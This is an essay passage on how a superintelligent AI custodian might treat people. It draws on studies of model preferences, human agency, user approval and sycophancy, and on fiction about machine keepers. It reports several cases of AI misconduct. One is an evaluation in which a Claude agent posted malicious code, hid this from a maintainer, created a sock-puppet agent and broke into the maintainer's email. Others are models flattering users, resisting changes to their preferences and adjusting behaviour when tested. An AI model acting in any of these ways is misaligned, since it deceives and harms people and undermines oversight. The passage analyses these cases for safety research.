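The direction of these preferences is more trustworthy than their size. Mazeika and colleagues assume that a model values *N* lives at *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *a* and *b* differ between countries. On this curve, small differences in value become large ratios of lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in *b* gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and a gap of 4.6 gives a hundred to one. The forced choice also means that a model can indicate that two lives are worth the same only by answering inconsistently.

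The same logarithmic curves are mildly good news about how much a weakly kind AI would share. They often fit well, which means each extra life adds less value than the one before. The concave AI described earlier had 10,001 galaxies, weighted its own projects 100 to 1 over humans, and gave humans one galaxy. With the same weights but logarithmic curves, it would give them 99. But the curves come from questions about lives and years of healthy life, and an AI might value galaxies for its own projects quite differently.

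Lives and healthy years are also close to subsistence. A model could weigh them perfectly and still place no value on people's freedom to leave their homes. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing for this when they labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models tended to rank outcomes lower if the power was coercive, though some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes remained moderately favourable to non-coercive power. An AI with both attitudes might object to confining people with walls and guards but not to managing them through persuasion, or perhaps by drugging their water.

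Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resistance to change would protect people if the AI's kindness was right to begin with, but they would have little chance of getting the AI to add anything its kindness lacked.

### Whether assistants leave decisions to people

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without flattering them or encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. That test of reflection is close to the informed approval that would rule out most manufactured contentment. A custodian that really had these values would find it hard to justify monitoring people with a camera in every room.

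Stated aims are easiest to check against conversations. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from five developers on six behaviours they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future. They had one AI write 500 messages for each behaviour and another grade the models' replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault.

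| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps a user act on an unusual value instead of steering them towards, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement buried in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student work out an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
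| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial missing fact before answering | 24.2% |

The test of value manipulation is the most relevant to a custodian. In each message, the user cares deeply about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Nudging a user away from palindromes and towards a better salary may be sound advice, but people under a custodian couldn't ignore it as easily as a user can. The things they wanted most might also look just as arbitrary to an AI.

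When users asked a model to make an important decision for them, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on this test and xAI's scored 17.8%.

The scores also changed quickly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The lower score isn't obviously worse, since Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people want an AI companion. But the drop suggests this behaviour depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. If concern for people's independence is equally easy to change, an AI wouldn't reliably inherit it from human writing.

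The benchmark is limited because its messages are all in English, an AI wrote them, and each conversation lasts one turn. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 crowdworkers graded 900 of the replies, the AI grader agreed more closely with their average than individual workers agreed with each other.

### What users approve of

People who use an assistant every day may care less about their independence than researchers do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

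Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a person who talked to Claude once a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one such conversation in a year if the cases were spread at random. But the risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software.

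In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote out romantic messages in full and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending these messages, and one summary quotes them as saying "It wasn't me."

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. An AI that learned from user approval would therefore learn to repeat mistakes that users don't notice, even as it learned to avoid the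 ones they do notice.

Developers often train an assistant with a *preference model*, a second AI that predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large samples. The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment changed little as the samples grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had favoured replies that preserved users' independence.

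Indifference is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it isn't safe either. If users approved of 80% of replies that help them decide and 82% of replies that decide for them, an AI that pursued approval hard enough would decide for them every time. Similarly, an AI that wanted living humans would keep them in cells if doing so saved 1% of its resources.

### Flattery in the newest models

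*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations for what people were already inclined to do than against it. On average, every model also agreed with people and flattered them. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, and apparently not much less.

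*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An AI custodian's warmth would therefore be poor evidence that it was telling people the truth.

Flattery can also damage community. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent on it, less inclined to behave well towards others, and less willing to make up in real conflicts. A town where everyone has an AI friend that always takes their side might end up with less friendship than a town without such AI. Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to wellbeing.

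A sycophantic AI at least pays attention to what people want. Today's assistants mostly get agreement by moving towards the user's opinion, but an AI custodian could also get it by changing the people in its care.

### High scores and actual help

Christiano's argument that an AI might well care slightly about people is one of the main reasons to hope that spared humans would live well. He also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this method a temporary fix because it rewards an AI for getting a high score and doesn't teach it to help people.

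Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. "It ran into humans as an obstacle," he said. The agent hid what it had done from the code's maintainer. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

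Models from the same family usually answer gently when lonely people tell them their troubles, but the maintainer was only a stranger in the way. Under an AI custodian, everyone would be in something like the maintainer's position, because people would no longer set the AI's tasks or grade its work.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat in this way on complex tasks. If other companies' models haven't improved as much, it could matter a great deal which company's AI ended up in charge.

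According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better grading to work for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if developers continue as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

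This doesn't contradict what he wrote about slight caring. An AI could take over because power helps it get what it was trained to get, and still slightly prefer that people have decent lives. He finds that prospect unacceptable. He told the audience that even if nobody died, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

### Two readings of the same behaviour

On the hopeful reading, models already have something like human concern for people. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models from different companies grow larger, their values become more alike, and suspect that shared training text is responsible. If so, models may pick up some kindness from human writing, whoever trains them. The researchers could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, so the preferences aren't only a matter of phrasing. In *Against Desperation* (2026), a short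 essay on LessWrong, Nissa Seru argues that people could flourish alongside AIs that aren't aligned in the way their makers intended.

But models also absorb human faults from human writing. The models that share a dislike of coercion also share political biases, and GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities presumably came from the same text.

Yudkowsky thinks current models' friendliness may be real and still not matter. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he writes that the part of a model that talks to people, and seems to want to obey them, doesn't seem to control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador to Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg probably believed the reassurances of peace he passed on to the Soviets, and he learned of the German invasion only hours before it began.

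This would explain how one family of models could comfort users and deceive a maintainer, and why GPT-4o denies preferences that its choices reveal. If Yudkowsky is right, studies of how kindly assistants talk examine only the part of the model that talks to people. But the part that carries out tasks also learned from human writing, and the fall in cheating suggests that training can change it. It is harder to tell whether training makes that part care about anyone or only makes it follow rules more reliably.

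In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of Claude's constitution, argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. That might prevent a takeover, but it offers little to people living after one, because the AI in charge of them has already stopped following instructions.

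### From a conversation to total power

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, argues that findings about today's models and fears about later ones are more compatible than they look, because they concern different kinds of system. The title goes too far for the question of spared humans, since the AI in charge of them might descend from today's models and inherit some of their preferences. But that AI would have a very different role and far more power, so kindness in current models is only weak evidence of how it would treat people.

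The assistants in these studies had nothing to gain by confining a user or stopping her from having children. They never had to weigh a person's freedom against billions of galaxies, and their answers can't show which of their preferences would survive centuries of reflection. Another problem is that models can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour, as Christiano said in his Toronto lectures (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

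Good manners are especially weak evidence that an AI cares deeply about people, because AIs that don't would have them too. Suppose half of all possible models care about people's freedom and half only appear to. If the first kind replies considerately 95% of the time and the second 90%, one considerate reply raises the chance that a model cares from 50% to about 51%. Suppose also that in 1% of runs the first kind would deceive a stranger who got in its way, while the second would do so in 10%. Seeing this deception in a randomly chosen run would lower the chance from 50% to about 9%.

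People discuss the GitHub case because it is alarming, so rates over many runs are better evidence than any single case. A better test would give a model lasting control over a simulated town, a good reason to restrict the residents, and no hint that anyone was watching. The last condition will be the hardest to meet as models get better at recognizing tests.

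## What fiction about superintelligent keepers can show

Nobody has run that test on an AI, but for almost eighty years writers have been imagining machines with lasting control over a town. Their stories can help show which losses people would mind, but not what an AI would do, because the writer decides that.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* for a story built to draw out a judgement. He first used it in 1980 to criticise John Searle's "Chinese room", a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Searle wanted readers to conclude that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett says such stories aren't arguments but are fine if people use them correctly. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, a video for Big Think,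 he compares them to Aesop's fables and calls them "persuasion machines".

*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a blog post, explains how Dennett tests an intuition pump, a thought experiment meant to prompt an intuitive judgement. He took the method from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who advised readers to "turn all the knobs", or vary the details of the story to see whether their judgement changes. If changing a detail that shouldn't matter changes the judgement, that detail was probably producing it. Comparing stories about superintelligent keepers allows a rough version of this test, because their details differ.

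### Five keepers

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), small black robots arrive in the town of Two Rivers with a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over driving because it is too dangerous for humans, and then nearly everything else. When their inventor tries to destroy their central brain, they operate on him, and he comes back happy, with no memory of his past. The robots want people to be safe and happy, but they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, as Kirkus Reviews puts it. People keep their families but lose meaningful activity and privacy. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI could care about people and still ruin their lives because it lacks one value.

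In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the world is run by ten human Controllers rather than an AI. They grow babies in bottles, sort them into castes and condition them to like the work they will do. A drug called soma relieves any unhappiness that remains. The Controllers' main motive, stability, is narrow, and they achieve it by abolishing families and discouraging people from being alone. That again supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but the novel also bears on the economic view. The lower castes do all the manual work, so a strike would be devastating, yet they never strike for better lives because they have learned to want the lives they have. Workers in Thompson's games can bargain because they want to keep their zinc. A keeper that could change what people want could remove that protection without taking away their ability to strike.

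The keepers in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are much kinder. Superintelligent Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people have all five goods and live for centuries without money or compulsory work. In *Excession*, a woman pauses her pregnancy for forty years while the ship she lives on looks after her. Other ships shun one that reads minds without permission. The novels come closest to Nesov's view, since the Minds can provide good lives and lose almost nothing by doing so. But the Culture's founders and their machines built the Minds to share its values, so Banks could assume the kindness that Nesov has to argue for.

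In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994), a computer that must not let humans come to harm gains control over physical reality, makes everyone immortal and grants almost any wish. Caroline, one of the oldest people alive, can have anything except a sense that her life has meaning, so she takes up a sport in which players die horribly and the computer revives them. People can go anywhere and meet anyone, but the computer is constantly involved in their lives, so they have no privacy from it. Because the computer is motivated by a rule against harm, the story supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the right kind of caring is needed, though Nesov would expect a good keeper to leave people some real problems.

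"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous author Iceman, is about an AI built to run a *My Little Pony* game. Its goal is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". It needs people's consent to upload them, but it is extremely good at persuading them. Once uploaded, they live as ponies among friends the AI has often made to suit them, while it turns the Earth into more computing hardware. Their lives go well by their own standards, as Nesov would predict. However, the requirement that they live as ponies resembles the faulty readings of "free people getting what they want" that Yudkowsky and Soares list.

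| | Community | Freedom of movement | Meaningful activity | Reproduction | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Families stay together | Only under supervision | Almost none | Not central to the story | None |
| *Brave New World* | Plenty of company, no families | Some, with permits and exile | Work and shallow games | None for nearly everyone | Very little |
| Culture novels | Yes | Yes, including leaving the Culture | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the Minds' custom |
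| *Prime Intellect* | Available | Almost unlimited | Plenty to do, little at stake | Not central to the story | None from the computer |
| "Friendship Is Optimal" | Yes, partly made to order | Inside the simulation | Made to order | Not central to the story | None from the AI |

### Why a story is poor evidence about an AI

These works are fiction and shouldn't count as evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had noticed that when he talked about advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but they treated them like historical cases.

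Yudkowsky made the same mistake. Someone argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such a link but doesn't seem very powerful. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

Part of the problem is that an author has to settle details that a forecaster can leave open. Williamson had to decide whether his keepers would let people drive, along with hundreds of other points. If a story has twenty independent details and each is as likely as not to come true, the chance that all of them do is about one in a million, while any single detail still has an even chance. So it makes more sense to ask whether a keeper would ban driving than whether the future will be like "With Folded Hands".

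*Brave New World* contains a good example of imaginary evidence. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers, says they once settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they had a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond treats this as proof that a society needs lower castes, but it proves nothing outside the novel because Huxley chose the result.

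Stories also misrepresent which keepers are likely. Writers need characters who can talk to each other and motives that readers can follow, and an indifferent AI has little reason to talk to anyone. If one possible keeper in ten cared about people, and writers were twenty times as likely to choose a given caring keeper as a given uncaring one, about 69% of the keepers in fiction would care. All four of the AIs above have goals about people's welfare, and none keeps humans for data or as a relic. Even a stranger machine tends to have understandable reasons. The supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical, according to *Artificial intelligence in fiction*.

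Stories need conflict, and this distorts the outcomes they show. If a kind keeper looks after everyone well, not much happens, and Banks set most of his plots among the Culture's spies, wars and less fortunate neighbours. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct wouldn't be much fun to watch. Neither would one in which everybody has a pleasant thousand years. Fiction therefore overrepresents keepers who mean well and do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that outcome from weak kindness, but novelists would write such stories whether or not it was likely.

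The stories aren't independent of each other either. In the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William Stoddard describes "With Folded Hands" as a new angle on Isaac Asimov's benevolent robots, which obey three laws that put human safety first. Williams's computer follows Asimov's laws too. The bad endings may show only that two authors saw the same dramatic possibility in Asimov. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws a storytelling device and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

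### Hopes and fears in 300 works

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed a much larger sample, 300 fictional and nonfictional works. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear, and they link each pair through the idea of control.

| Hope | Matching fear | An example from the five works |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality, or much longer lives | Inhumanity, or losing one's identity | People becoming uploaded ponies |
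| Ease, or a life free of work | Obsolescence, or becoming redundant | Underhill, an android salesman whom the robots in Two Rivers put out of business |
| Gratification of one's desires | Alienation, as humans become redundant to each other | Friends made to order by an AI |
| Dominance over others | Uprising, as AI turns against people | None, since these keepers don't turn against people |

Two of these fears correspond closely to goods among the five, since obsolescence threatens meaningful activity and alienation threatens community. The other three goods, movement, reproduction and privacy, have no category of their own. Anyone who learned about keepers only from such works might overlook these goods, even though human keepers routinely deny them to animals.

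Cave and Dihal argue that such hopes and fears can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even when those hopes and fears have little to do with the technology. *Scary Robots* surveyed the British public about eight claims drawn from their framework. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, excited people more than they worried them. The promise that AI would satisfy people's desires therefore worried them more than it excited them, which suggests that many people would be wary of the bargain in "Friendship Is Optimal". But the respondents were judging short claims about AI in general, and few were probably thinking about life under a custodian.

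### Turning the knobs on meaningful activity

Fiction is useful for separating conditions that usually occur together, because a writer can remove one and leave the rest. Most people who have company also have some privacy and some say over whether to have children, so it is hard to tell from ordinary life which of these they would miss most.

Meaningful activity is the best example. In Williamson's, Banks's and Williams's stories, machines can do almost everything better than people can. Yet the three worlds don't seem equally bleak, which suggests that the machines' superiority alone doesn't make life pointless. In Banks's *Look to Windward*, a composer asks the Mind that runs his world whether it could write music as good as his, and it says it could. They then discuss mountaineers who struggle to a summit and find people who flew there for a picnic. The mountaineers have still climbed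 the mountain, and the composer keeps writing music.

Underhill can't do anything of the kind because the robots won't let him. Caroline can do whatever she likes, but the computer repairs any physical harm, so very little she does has lasting consequences. Readers who feel sorry for Underhill and Caroline but not for the composer are reacting to the ban and the missing consequences rather than to the machines' superiority. This suggests that a custodian could leave people with meaningful activity by letting them try things and fail, and that life under a superintelligence wouldn't have to be as empty as many people find it under Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

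The three stories differ in many other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Dennett also thinks a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. By that rule, readers should trust their reaction to Williamson's ban on driving more than their reaction to a computer that rewrites physics.

### Whose losses readers notice

Nobody in Two Rivers goes hungry, and the robots' inventor says he is happy after his operation, but readers still find the ending horrible. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018 as a notable pro-freedom work, though libertarians are an unusually receptive audience for it. In *Brave New World*, most citizens would say they like their lives, and few readers accept their judgment. These reactions are a rough measure of informed approval, because readers know what the keeper has done and their own minds haven't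 been altered by it.

But readers compare each world with their own lives, and De Brigard's experiments with the experience machine suggest that people favour whatever life they think they already have. Someone who grew up in Huxley's world might find parenthood as disturbing as readers find babies grown in bottles. Williamson later traced the feeling of smothering care in his story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was terrified by the surroundings and kept him too long in a crib his father had built.

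Most of these authors also chose to write about misfits. Huxley's main characters include a man who feels inferior to the rest of his caste and an outsider who grew up on a reservation. Caroline is so unhappy that she helps persuade the computer to undo its whole world, and she and its creator end up on an Earth with no other people. A contented neighbour might have described the same events as a catastrophe. To test the judgement these novels prompt, a reader would have to reimagine each one from the point of view of someone who liked living there.
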